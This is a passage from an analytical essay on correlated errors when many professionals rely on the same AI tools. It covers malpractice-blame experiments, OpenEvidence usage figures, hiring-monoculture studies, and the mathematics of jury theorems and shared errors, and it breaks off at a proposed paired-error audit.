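Reading each scan twice, first without the AI, takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). A hospital that bought the AI to get through more scans may not want to pay for both readings. The experiment also tested only a case in which the AI was right. It is not known whether jurors would give a radiologist the same credit if the AI had also missed the bleed, which is when an independent first reading would matter most for patients.

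### From vignettes to courtrooms and clinics

These experiments measure how lay people assign blame after reading a short description. Random assignment shows that the changes in the AI's role caused the changes in blame. The *Nature Health* participants also received a realistic instruction on the custom-based standard of care.

The vignettes leave out much of what happens at a trial. Tobia and colleagues note that one side's expert might defend taking the AI's advice while the other side's attacks it. Jurors also have to reach a verdict together, so a 73% share of individual participants doesn't translate into a 73% chance that the patient wins. Most claims settle before a verdict. Settlements depend partly on what each side expects a jury to do, so the experiments have some indirect relevance, but they contain no data on settlement sums or on what malpractice insurers charge or require.

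Real verdicts may take a while. In Cook County, Illinois, according to Berlin's figures, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology came into use. The first over CT came after eight years, and the first over MRI after four.

The experiments also leave open what doctors do. A doctor might never have heard of these findings, or might overreact to a headline about them. Surveys could help here, but the available ones mostly measure something else:

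- In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 staff at a single Romanian center, people with a more defensive attitude were less inclined to adopt AI (a correlation of −0.31).
- AMA's *White House AI Action Plan*, a policy document from the American Medical Association, likewise describes liability as a top concern for physicians and a cause of hesitation about adopting AI.
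- *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey it also cites, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcomes, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

None of these surveys asked whether fear of a lawsuit leads doctors to follow an AI's answer against their own judgment. If anything, the first two suggest that this fear slows adoption, which would delay convergence on a few products. The same fear could still increase deference after adoption, because a doctor who would prefer not to have the AI may hesitate to overrule it once the hospital has switched it on. It is plausible that doctors defer to AI because jurors might blame them for overruling it, but so far this is an inference.

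### The American Medical Association's proposals

Doctors' representatives regard the risk as real. In late October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy it. According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), its principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that shift the cost of a claim from one party to another.

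In November the AMA turned to legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, lists its main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
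- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible when they require the use of a particular product and it causes harmful errors.

The AMA has an interest in protecting its members, but its complaint has some force. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A doctor can therefore be legally responsible for a decision while facing extra blame for not following the software's recommendation.

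The effect on shared errors would depend on the drafting. If "used as intended" came to mean "followed the recommendation", the law would protect doctors who defer and leave those who override open to liability, a much larger asymmetry than any the mock jurors showed. Protecting documented, reasoned overrides as well would avoid this. The disclosure rule looks more clearly useful, since jurors would see error rates, which the *NEJM AI* experiment suggests makes them more tolerant of a doctor who disagreed. It would also make them more tolerant of shared misses. The demand concerning required products targets convergence most directly, because a hospital that had to pay for the errors of a product it imposed would have a reason to let its doctors disagree with the product.

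## Records of use: how many professionals rely on the same products

Most American doctors have used the same AI product, a chatbot called OpenEvidence. It uses medical journals and guidelines to answer clinical questions, and it cites its sources. It is free for clinicians who sign up with their federal provider number, and advertising from drug and device companies funds it. It came out in 2024, and its maker has reported very fast growth since.

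| Period | The company's own count for the United States |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About 3 million consultations a month |
| December 2025 | About 18 million consultations |
| March 10, 2026 | 1 million consultations in one day |
| April 2026 | Nearly 27 million clinical encounters, about 650,000 physicians |
| May 2026 | 30 million questions and consultations |

The figures up to March come from two OpenEvidence press releases, one announcing new funding in January 2026 and the other marking its first day with a million consultations (OpenEvidence, 2026). The company gave the April figures to NBC News, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), and the May figure to The New York Times.

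### Checking the company's figures

Better evidence came on October 15, 2026, when *JAMA* published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of the platform's use from January 2024 to June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. About 952,000 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent some 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The study isn't fully independent, because three of its authors work for OpenEvidence and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform.

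Even so, its numbers are lower than the company's. If 650,000 physicians are 65% of the total, the country has about a million. The 556,200 physicians in the study are then about 56% of the profession, and that includes anyone who asked a single question in two and a half years. (The study may have left out some accounts that the company counts.)

The company's claims about daily use look even weaker. In January it said that more than 40% of American physicians used the product every day on average, and by July it said "the majority" did. The 703,265 people active in June 2026 were 74% of everyone who had ever used the platform, and they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If physicians were as active as the others, about 410,000 of them, or roughly 41% of the profession, would have used it at some point during the month, rather than every day.

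Doximity, which competes with OpenEvidence, surveyed 3,151 physicians between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that 37% used AI of any kind at least daily. The American Medical Association polled nearly 1,700 physicians in early 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*, 81% used AI professionally, but only 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, the task closest to what OpenEvidence does.

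So the company probably overstates how often doctors use its product. Still, perhaps two in five physicians use this one product in a given month, which is a lot of concentration, and it reached that share in less than three years.

### How much of the market, and how much of the work

Doctors who use OpenEvidence often use other AI products too. For *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists* (2026), Bressman, Auerbach and colleagues surveyed 255 hospitalists (doctors who care for patients admitted to hospital) at eight institutions. About two thirds had used a language model in clinical work. Of those, 88.9% had used OpenEvidence, 58.5% ChatGPT and 26.9% Google's Gemini, according to another abstract of the paper. The first two shares add up to 147.4%, so at least 47% of the users must have tried both OpenEvidence and ChatGPT. These doctors could in principle check one against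 the other, but how many mistakes this would catch depends on how far the models' errors overlap.

A randomized study called NOHARM recorded which resources 101 American generalist physicians used while working through cases. One group could consult anything they liked. That group used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of responses and all other outside AI chatbots combined in 19.8%, according to a July release from OpenEvidence (2026). The company presented this as a victory over all its competitors combined, though the margin was only 2.5 percentage points. At least 57.9% of the group's responses involved no outside chatbot.

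Records of practice also suggest that doctors consult AI for a minority of their patients. Twenty-seven million encounters a month is two or three per physician per working day, depending on which count of users is right. In another survey of hospitalists, by Bagla and colleagues (2026), most respondents used AI in under a quarter of their encounters. In Bressman's survey, only half of those who used language models used them frequently.

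A shared flaw would therefore affect only some decisions, mainly those where doctors are unsure, because that is when they look things up. In the *JAMA* study, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Surgeons asked about nonsurgical topics 70% of the time, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026). *OpenEvidence* (2026), from the medical-AI site iamedicale.org, notes that doctors are least able to judge the answers to questions outside their own field. About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis, but most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions.

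### What doctors did before

Doctors relied on shared sources long before chatbots, so OpenEvidence should be compared with what it replaces. Around 2000, researchers watched 103 family physicians and recorded 1,101 questions that came up during patient care. The physicians looked for answers to only 36% of them, nearly always from colleagues or printed material. By 2022, another study found that doctors could answer 93% of their questions online, mostly from summaries others had written, though about a third of the answers took more than five minutes to find.

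When doctors would otherwise have left a question unanswered, a chatbot that is usually right is probably an improvement, and any errors it introduces have to be weighed against the questions that used to go unanswered. Doctors who would otherwise have read a published summary were already relying on a few common texts. The loss of independence is clearest when the chatbot replaces a conversation with a colleague, because different colleagues might have given different answers.

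Relative to their share of the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduation were the product's heaviest users, followed by residents and fellows. The company offers board-exam preparation, and clinicians can earn continuing-education credit for the questions they ask in practice. Doctors who trained with a product may reproduce some of its gaps even when working without it, which could eventually affect comparisons between doctors with AI and doctors without it.

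### Integration into hospital records

A hospital's record system largely determines which tools its doctors have available, and the market for these systems is concentrated. KLAS Research, which tracks hospital software, reported that about 42% of American acute-care hospitals used Epic at the end of 2024 and about 23% used Oracle Health. An AI product that either company turned on by default would reach a large part of the profession without any doctor choosing it.

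OpenEvidence is trying to be available in every U.S. health system. In December 2026 it launched a version that works with any certified health record system and has no license or integration fee, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). The company says it already partners with more than 500 health systems and provider groups. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, more than 60% of queries drew on the patient's record six months after that feature launched.

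Integration with patient records can make shared errors more or less likely. Two doctors who type their own questions about a patient will describe the case differently, and the second may mention a detail that changes the answer. If the software fills in the case from the record, both queries start from the same facts, with the same errors and omissions. But the product can also draw on each hospital's own protocols, so doctors at different hospitals may get different advice.

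### Which models are underneath

Counting products can understate concentration when several share an underlying model. OpenEvidence says its system consists of proprietary medical models for different sub-specialties and another model that routes each question to the right one. In its January announcement, the company says the models were trained only on medical journals and medical data, and it names no outside model. In September 2026 it announced three new production models and a model called Darwin, which scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Two doctors who ask the same question will presumably be routed to the same specialist model, so having many internal models doesn't give them independent opinions.

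Legal vendors have disclosed more, and their disclosures show that competing products use models from the same developers. Casetext said in 2023 that its assistant, CoCounsel, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, bought Casetext that year. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, launched Lexis+ AI with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Harvey, a start-up that sells to large law firms, built its product on OpenAI's models and said in 2025 that it would add Anthropic's and Google's.

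A lawyer who checked Harvey's answer with CoCounsel in 2023 could have been using OpenAI's technology both times. The two products searched different legal materials, so they could still disagree about which cases exist or matter. They were more likely to make the same mistakes in reasoning about a case both had found. As vendors add more models, it becomes less certain that two products use the same one, but also harder for a lawyer to know which model produced an answer.

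### Consulting without deferring

Professionals who use an AI model do not always defer to it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that physicians with AI did better than those with conventional resources, but often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them. Many AI systems scored higher alone than the physicians did with AI. If the physicians had included those recommendations, the combined answers would have beaten both.

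This is less reassuring than it might seem, because it shows doctors leaving out good advice, and a doctor who does that won't necessarily leave out bad advice too. Shared errors depend on whether doctors reject the answers that are wrong.

More worryingly, Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* relays that most of the doctors NBC interviewed opened the cited sources only when a result surprised them. This is a sensible way to save time and should catch strange answers, but it would miss a wrong answer that fits what the doctor already expected, and doctors with similar training will tend to expect similar things. Some clinicians told NBC that the product occasionally made mistakes or exaggerated, particularly on rare conditions, where many doctors won't have firm enough expectations for a wrong answer to surprise them.

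### Have human judgments converged?

If people absorb the errors of a common tool, their judgments should drift toward the tool's answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this drift on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events and later learn the outcome. Spiro argues that a shared AI bias can harm a crowd's judgment only if the models have systematic biases, different models have the same ones, and people adopt them.

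GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that had already been resolved. All three overestimated this probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

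The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the shared flaw. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When something unlikely happens, every forecaster who sensibly called it unlikely gets a large error in the same direction, so some of the correlation comes from unpredictable events.

For the third condition, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 on 179 questions that were open at both times. The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But the correct answer was often in that direction too, so the crowd could have moved that way by learning more over time. After Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. When a model's forecast was 10 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved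 about 0.2 points toward it (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

The test did not show that the third condition held, but Spiro calculates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second forecast also dates from around February 2023, when few people had been using ChatGPT for more than two months, and the models whose influence Spiro measured came out later. Metaculus forecasters as a group were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A family doctor with a question about a rare cancer has more reason to defer.

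Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were biased. Before ChatGPT, the human pattern resembled that of the models (a correlation of 0.87 across five topics), but afterwards the resemblance disappeared. Five topics are far too few to establish a trend. If the early resemblance is real, though, it suggests that the models learned their biases from people. A model consulted by a professional may then confirm a mistake that the profession was already making.

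### A better measure, from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measures how many errors employers have in common more directly than market share, which can't settle the question. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play online games and uses the results to decide whether to recommend them. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

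The researchers first counted how many employers used exactly the same model. They found 42 models in use at more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one. That is about 1% of the 12,090 possible pairs among the 156 employers, even though all of them had the same vendor and a market-share figure would have grouped them together. The true number may be higher, because the vendor could have stored one model under two names.

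The researchers then checked whether the same people were rejected from every job they applied for. If four jobs each independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. The researchers' own baseline used each job's actual rejection rate, and more people were rejected from every job than it predicted, however many jobs they applied for. The researchers also analyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large companies, which did not all use one vendor. Those results matched what independent decisions would produce.

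The excess isn't necessarily error, because the researchers had no separate measure of who would have been good at the job. Part of it could also come from shared inputs. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt someone's applications for most of a year, much as a mistake in a medical record could affect how several doctors treat a patient.

Researchers could apply the method to medicine. They would need to know which version of which model each hospital used, and to find patients whom at least two doctors had assessed. They could then compare the share of patients whom both doctors got wrong with the share expected from the doctors' separate error rates. Medicine has an advantage over hiring because a later biopsy or scan often reveals who was right. The expected share would have to account for how difficult the cases were, because two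 doctors working without AI also tend to miss the same hard cases.

The hiring researchers could also rerun the vendor's models. They ran a sample of applicants through 495 models and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52. A medical vendor could similarly run each hospital's version on stored cases whose diagnosis is now known, and look for patients whom every version misses. It would have to run each case several times, because language models don't always repeat their answers. The vendor would also have to agree, as pymetrics did, and the hiring researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data.

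## The mathematics of shared errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem that makes the usual argument for a second opinion precise. It applies to groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as it grows. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members lowers that chance.

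When readers are accurate, adding more of them quickly lowers the error rate of a majority vote. If each reader independently errs on 10% of cases, the majority vote of three readers is wrong on 2.8%, of five on 0.9% and of seven on 0.3%.

These figures assume that voters are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that real voters are well known to violate this assumption, and they blame the assumption for the theorem's misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. From premises they find easier to defend, they proved the weaker result that large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

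In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that independence and competence are in tension. The British family doctors whose pooled diagnoses did worse mostly on the harder cases may be an example. On any one of those cases, the doctors' errors may well have been independent. But if most of the doctors got those cases wrong, Condorcet's assumption of competence failed.

### How many judges a group is worth

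Correlated judges still add something to one another. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual group. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes this formula from survey statistics. It follows from the variance of an average. The average of n independent judgments has 1/n of the variance of a single judgment, because errors in different directions cancel. Shared errors don't cancel, so with correlation r the average has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judgment's variance. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

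| Average correlation | 2 judges | 3 judges | 10 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges count as about ten. A million would also count as about ten, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r. Small panels lose much less, with three judges still counting as 2.5. A slight correlation therefore barely affects a second opinion, but it removes most of the evidence in a whole profession's agreement. When an expert witness testifies that a thousand colleagues follow some practice, the court may be hearing about ten opinions' worth of evidence, even if none of them uses AI. (Nine language models that Kohli tested counted as about two.)

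The formula works best when all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. It does not give a panel's error rate, which also depends on how the errors arise.

### Three readers and a model

The three readers from the earlier example each err independently on 10% of cases and decide by majority. Suppose they now have a model that errs on 5% of cases, independently of their own errors. On each case, each reader adopts the model's answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise judges alone.

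Each reader's error rate falls to 6.0% (0.8 × 5% plus 0.2 × 10%). To find the panel's error rate, take the cases the model gets wrong and the cases it gets right separately:

- When the model is wrong, each reader errs with probability 0.82, and the majority errs 91% of the time.
- When the model is right, each reader errs with probability 0.02, and the majority errs about 0.1% of the time.

Weighting these by 5% and 95% gives a panel error of 4.7%, up from 2.8%, even though all three readers have improved.

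| Chance that a reader adopts the model's answer | Model's error | One reader's error | Panel's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (not used) | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 5% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

When readers adopt the model's answer a fifth of the time, the panel errs on 2.7% of cases, slightly less than it did without the model. This is because each deferral makes a reader more likely to be right, but two readers pick up the same error from the model only when both defer on the same case. Both defer on 4% of cases if each has a 20% chance of deferring, and on 64% if each has an 80% chance. With this model, the panel errs more often than it would without it once the chance of deferring passes about 27%.

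Under heavy deference, the panel's error rate ends up close to the model's, so the effect depends on whether the model errs more often than the panel used to. The model with a 5% error rate makes the panel worse, even though it errs half as often as any of the readers. Heavy deference to a model that errs on 2% of cases lowers the panel's error rate to 1.9%. At 80% deference, the break-even point is a model error rate of about 2.9%.

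Many decisions get only one reader, though, and for these, heavy deference to the 5% model lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.0%. If a profession sends some cases to a single reader and the rest to a panel of three, heavy deference lowers the total number of errors unless panels handle more than about two thirds of the cases. Probably no profession reviews that much of its work so thoroughly. But panels probably get the cases where a mistake would be most serious, so a count of errors may understate the harm.

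### Why each firm might choose the shared algorithm anyway

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed why a group might keep deferring even when deference makes the group worse. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

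The firm that hires first should use whichever is more accurate, the algorithm or its own evaluator. The choice is less obvious for the firm that hires second, because if both firms use the algorithm, the second gets the algorithm's second choice, while its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion on everyone still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee that has hired its top choice and has one more place to fill. The committee can take the next name on its list or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch. Under fairly natural assumptions, meeting again is better.

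Suppose your rival uses the algorithm, and it gradually improves from the evaluators' level of accuracy. At first you do better with your own evaluator, because independence helps you more than a tiny gain in accuracy. Eventually the algorithm becomes so accurate that you do better using it too. At some level of accuracy in between, you do equally well either way.

There is a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. At that level, a firm using its own evaluator would do better if its rival also used one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although both would still gain by giving it up together. The result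 resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver sensibly takes it.

The loss in their examples is small. With three candidates and one natural set of assumptions, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used evaluators. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The paradox also arises only if the algorithm is just somewhat better than the evaluators, since a much better one is worth sharing. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another it can help.

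The conflict between individual and group also arises in the three-reader panel, although the proof itself relies on two firms being unable to hire the same person, and diagnosis has no such limit. If two readers defer 80% of the time and the third stops consulting the model, the panel's error falls from 4.7% to 3.9%, but the third reader's own error rises from 6.0% to 10%. A hospital or court that judges readers individually will therefore rate the third reader as the worst of the three, even though that reader helps the panel most.

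### Many employers and one applicant

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) extended the comparison to markets with many firms and found a much larger effect. Each applicant has a true value, which firms estimate with random error. Under monoculture all firms share one estimate, while under polyculture each firm makes its own, with independent errors. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best.

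Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is above the cutoff, so only the applicant's highest estimate matters. Suppose one applicant is better than another, but a single estimate ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. With many independent estimates of each, the better applicant's highest estimate almost always exceeds the other's, if very large errors are rare enough. As the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, even if every firm is a poor judge. Under monoculture, adding firms does not reduce these mistakes.

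Monoculture has one clear advantage in this model. Anyone who gets an offer gets offers from every firm, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice of employer.

In medicine, polyculture would help catch disease because only one of many doctors has to spot it, but it would also produce extra false alarms unless someone weighs the doctors' opinions against each other. The hiring model has a fixed number of jobs, so firms raise their cutoff when applicants have more chances to impress them. Doctors face no similar pressure to raise their threshold for a diagnosis. If ten doctors each independently raise a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients, about 40% of healthy patients who see all ten will get at least one.

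If every firm bought a different AI product, the market would also fall short of Peng and Garg's polyculture. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had picked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably poor matches for the job, so errors don't account for the whole gap.

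### Does it matter that people already make the same mistakes?

Hedden and Raghavan object that both models treat errors under polyculture as independent, when neither people nor algorithms make independent errors. The three-reader panel shows roughly how much this matters.

If each reader's error rate stays at 10%, but 4 of those percentage points come from cases that every reader misses and the remaining errors are independent, the unaided panel errs on 5.1% of cases instead of 2.8%. If the readers defer 80% of the time to the model with the 5% error rate, the panel errs on 5.0%, so deference no longer makes it worse. With 3 shared points instead of 4, deference still raises the panel's error rate, from 4.4% to 4.9%.

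So the objection succeeds if a bit under two fifths of each reader's mistakes are ones that everyone makes. This is plausible for some kinds of case and not for others, and it isn't specific to hiring. Of Hedden and Raghavan's replies, this one carries over most easily to medicine and law. It also means that a hospital has to measure its panels' own error rate to know whether deference will help them.

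### Does competition limit the loss?

Hedden and Raghavan also reply that firms aren't forced to share an algorithm. If everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm that finds good people the algorithm overlooks can hire them cheaply, so firms will look for independent information whenever it is worth having.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, let any number of firms choose among any number of private and shared sources of advice. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper with Raghavan.) They show that when no firm can gain by switching, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best possible combination of choices.

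The proof starts with the people hired under the best combination and identifies those whom an earlier firm would already have taken under the firms' actual choices. If those people account for at least half of the total value, the firms already have half, because they have hired them. If they account for less, more than half of the value was still available when each firm's turn came, and each firm could have claimed its part by switching to the source it uses in the best combination. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting more than half.

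Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring, and for hiring it probably is. Three things make it less so for diagnosis.

The theorem guarantees only half of the best possible outcome, which would be a terrible result for a cancer service. Actual losses may be far smaller than in this worst case, but the theorem doesn't rule out losses that doctors would consider very serious.

The theorem also assumes that, for any two candidates, each source of advice is at least as likely to rank them correctly as to reverse them. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if a source can be twice as likely to reverse a pair as to rank it correctly, the guarantee drops from a half to a fifth of the best outcome. With no limit on the bias, there is no fixed guarantee, and they constructed a case, which they call unrealistic, where the loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. A model that always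 misses one presentation of a disease has this kind of bias, so the theorem offers little reassurance about such blind spots, although it is reassuring about random errors.

The remaining difficulty is that an employer who spots an overlooked candidate gains a good employee, while a radiologist who spots a tumor the model missed gets at most some gratitude. Doctors who depart from custom also risk a lawsuit, but the mock-jury experiments suggest that this pressure is modest, so medicine's main problem is probably the lack of reward.

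Hedden and Raghavan discuss fields where nothing forces people to make different choices, such as film awards. If every ceremony honored the same actor, people would watch only the first, so later ceremonies would have a reason to differ. Drug companies that share an algorithm wouldn't all pursue its top-ranked compound, because only one can patent it. But patients seeking a second opinion don't usually want it to differ just for the sake of differing. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

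Litigation is closer to hiring. A lawyer who finds an argument that the other side's AI missed may win the case, and the client will pay for that. Competition should therefore be fairly good at exposing errors that opposing lawyers share. It would expose far fewer errors in contracts and wills, which people usually don't challenge until years later.

Competition between vendors could also help doctors. A company could advertise that its product catches the presentation the market leader misses. For this to work, hospitals would need to compare products on more than overall accuracy.

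### Can one system contain many opinions?

Hedden and Raghavan's most ambitious reply is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, a single system that combines the outputs of several models. Everyone then relies on the same system, but it contains all the information that separate decision-makers would have had.

They tested this by simulating a market with 1,000 candidates. Under polyculture, each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate. Under the ensemble, all firms used the average of those estimates. Firms hired the best people with the ensemble, slightly worse people under polyculture, and noticeably worse people with an ordinary shared algorithm. The ensemble did best because every decision used all the information, while under polyculture each firm used only its own estimate.

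The same approach works for the three-reader panel. If two readers work without the model and the model, which has a 5% error rate, casts the third vote, the panel errs on 1.9% of cases. Three unaided readers err on 2.8%, and three who mostly defer to the model err on 4.7%. The panel with the model as a voter also needs one fewer reader.

This is the most encouraging result of the arithmetic, but it depends on readers who form an opinion without the model. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge the equivalent problem in hiring, where combining hiring managers' judgments would require asking every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. Having two radiologists work without the model raises the same objection about cost as reading every scan twice.

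Combining several AI models is much cheaper, and a vendor could do it without asking anyone. But combining models can't make their errors more independent. Kohli tried established methods of combining the nine models' votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have achieved.

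Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when models trained on the same dataset can avoid all failing on the same case. Some failures come from chance in the training process, so training again on the same data may produce a model that gets the case right. For one class of training methods, they proved that the probability of every model failing on a case shrinks exponentially with the number of models. Other failures come from the data. Suppose a condition has a rare form that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, and a developer trains ten models on the records of the same 1,000 patients. There is a 37% chance that none of those patients has the rare form, which would leave all ten models with no examples of it to learn from.

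Increasing the data to 5,000 patients reduces the chance of missing the rare form entirely to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that for failures of this kind, some such increase in data is unavoidable in the worst case, however the developer trains the models. Real medical datasets are far larger, but they can still contain very few patients with a particular rare presentation, or none from the kind of clinic where it usually appears. The models in an ensemble would then all confidently give the same wrong answer.

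### Learning which treatment works

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that a group can stop learning too early when it shares all its information. Critics had barely developed this objection.

Suppose two drugs treat a condition, and each doctor prescribes whichever has the better record so far. If the better drug happens to do badly in its first few patients, doctors stop prescribing it, so its record never improves. In a simulation with 1,000 decisions, several groups with separate records identified the better option more often than one group with a shared record. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that this holds in general if the process runs for long enough.

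The reason is simple. If one shared system has a 10% chance of settling on the worse drug, three separate systems with independent luck have only a 0.1% chance of all doing so. As long as one of them settles on the better drug, the combined records will eventually include many patients on each, and anyone who compares them can see which works better. (A misleading early trial that all three systems learned from would make their luck less independent and raise the 0.1%.)

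The theorem assumes that everyone can choose the same option, as doctors can when they prescribe a drug. It applies less fully to hiring, because firms can't all hire the same person and most have to try someone further down the list. The objection is therefore stronger in medicine than in hiring, the field Hedden and Raghavan mainly write about. It also gives a mathematical basis to the worry that a system that always recommends a drug will never produce evidence about radiation.

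Randomized trials are a good remedy in medicine, since they deliberately give some patients each treatment. Hedden and Raghavan add that a group can learn enough if even a small fraction of its members ignore the recommendation. But trials are expensive and cover a limited number of questions, and the doctors who ignore the recommendation would have to keep doing so.

### Is disagreement just noise?

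Much of the disagreement among professionals doesn't come from insight. Two radiologists who disagree about whether a scan shows a tumor can't both be right, and a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on who is on duty. On this view, a model that makes everyone give the same answer fixes a problem, and concern about lost diversity is sentimental.

When a decision rests on one opinion, nothing cancels the random error in it, so a more accurate model is an improvement. Combining several opinions can change this. Suppose accountants value a company independently, and each is typically off by 10%, as often too high as too low, while a model's valuation is always 5% too high. The model is typically more accurate than a single accountant. But the average of four accountants is typically off by 5%, the same as the model, and the average of nine by only 3.3%. If all nine use the model, their average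 is still 5% too high, because averaging can't cancel an error they all share.

However, variation helps only when separate errors replace shared ones, and it does harm when it merely adds more errors. A vendor could reduce the correlation between doctors by making its model give each of them a few random wrong answers. If a model that errs on 5% of cases also had a 5% chance of reversing its answer, right or wrong, each time a reader consulted it, a panel of three readers who always followed it would err on 5.7% of cases instead of 5%. The errors would be less correlated, but both the individual readers and the panel would do worse.

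The size of occasional errors and the way the group reaches its decision also matter. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, showed that their earlier result reverses if wildly wrong estimates are common enough. One high estimate is enough to get a place, so a weak applicant needs only one badly mistaken evaluator. With many evaluators, the market ends up choosing people at random, and a single shared estimate would do better. The medical equivalent is a patient who sees doctor after doctor until one recommends an operation. A majority vote is much safer, because two sensible doctors can outvote one who is badly wrong.

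## Tests of whether models and doctors fail on the same cases

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals use a paired-error audit to measure how often a doctor and a model are wrong about the same case, which accuracy scores don't show. The doctor and the model diagnose the same cases separately, and reviewers score both against the correct diagnosis. The researchers illustrate the audit with invented figures for 1,000 cases.

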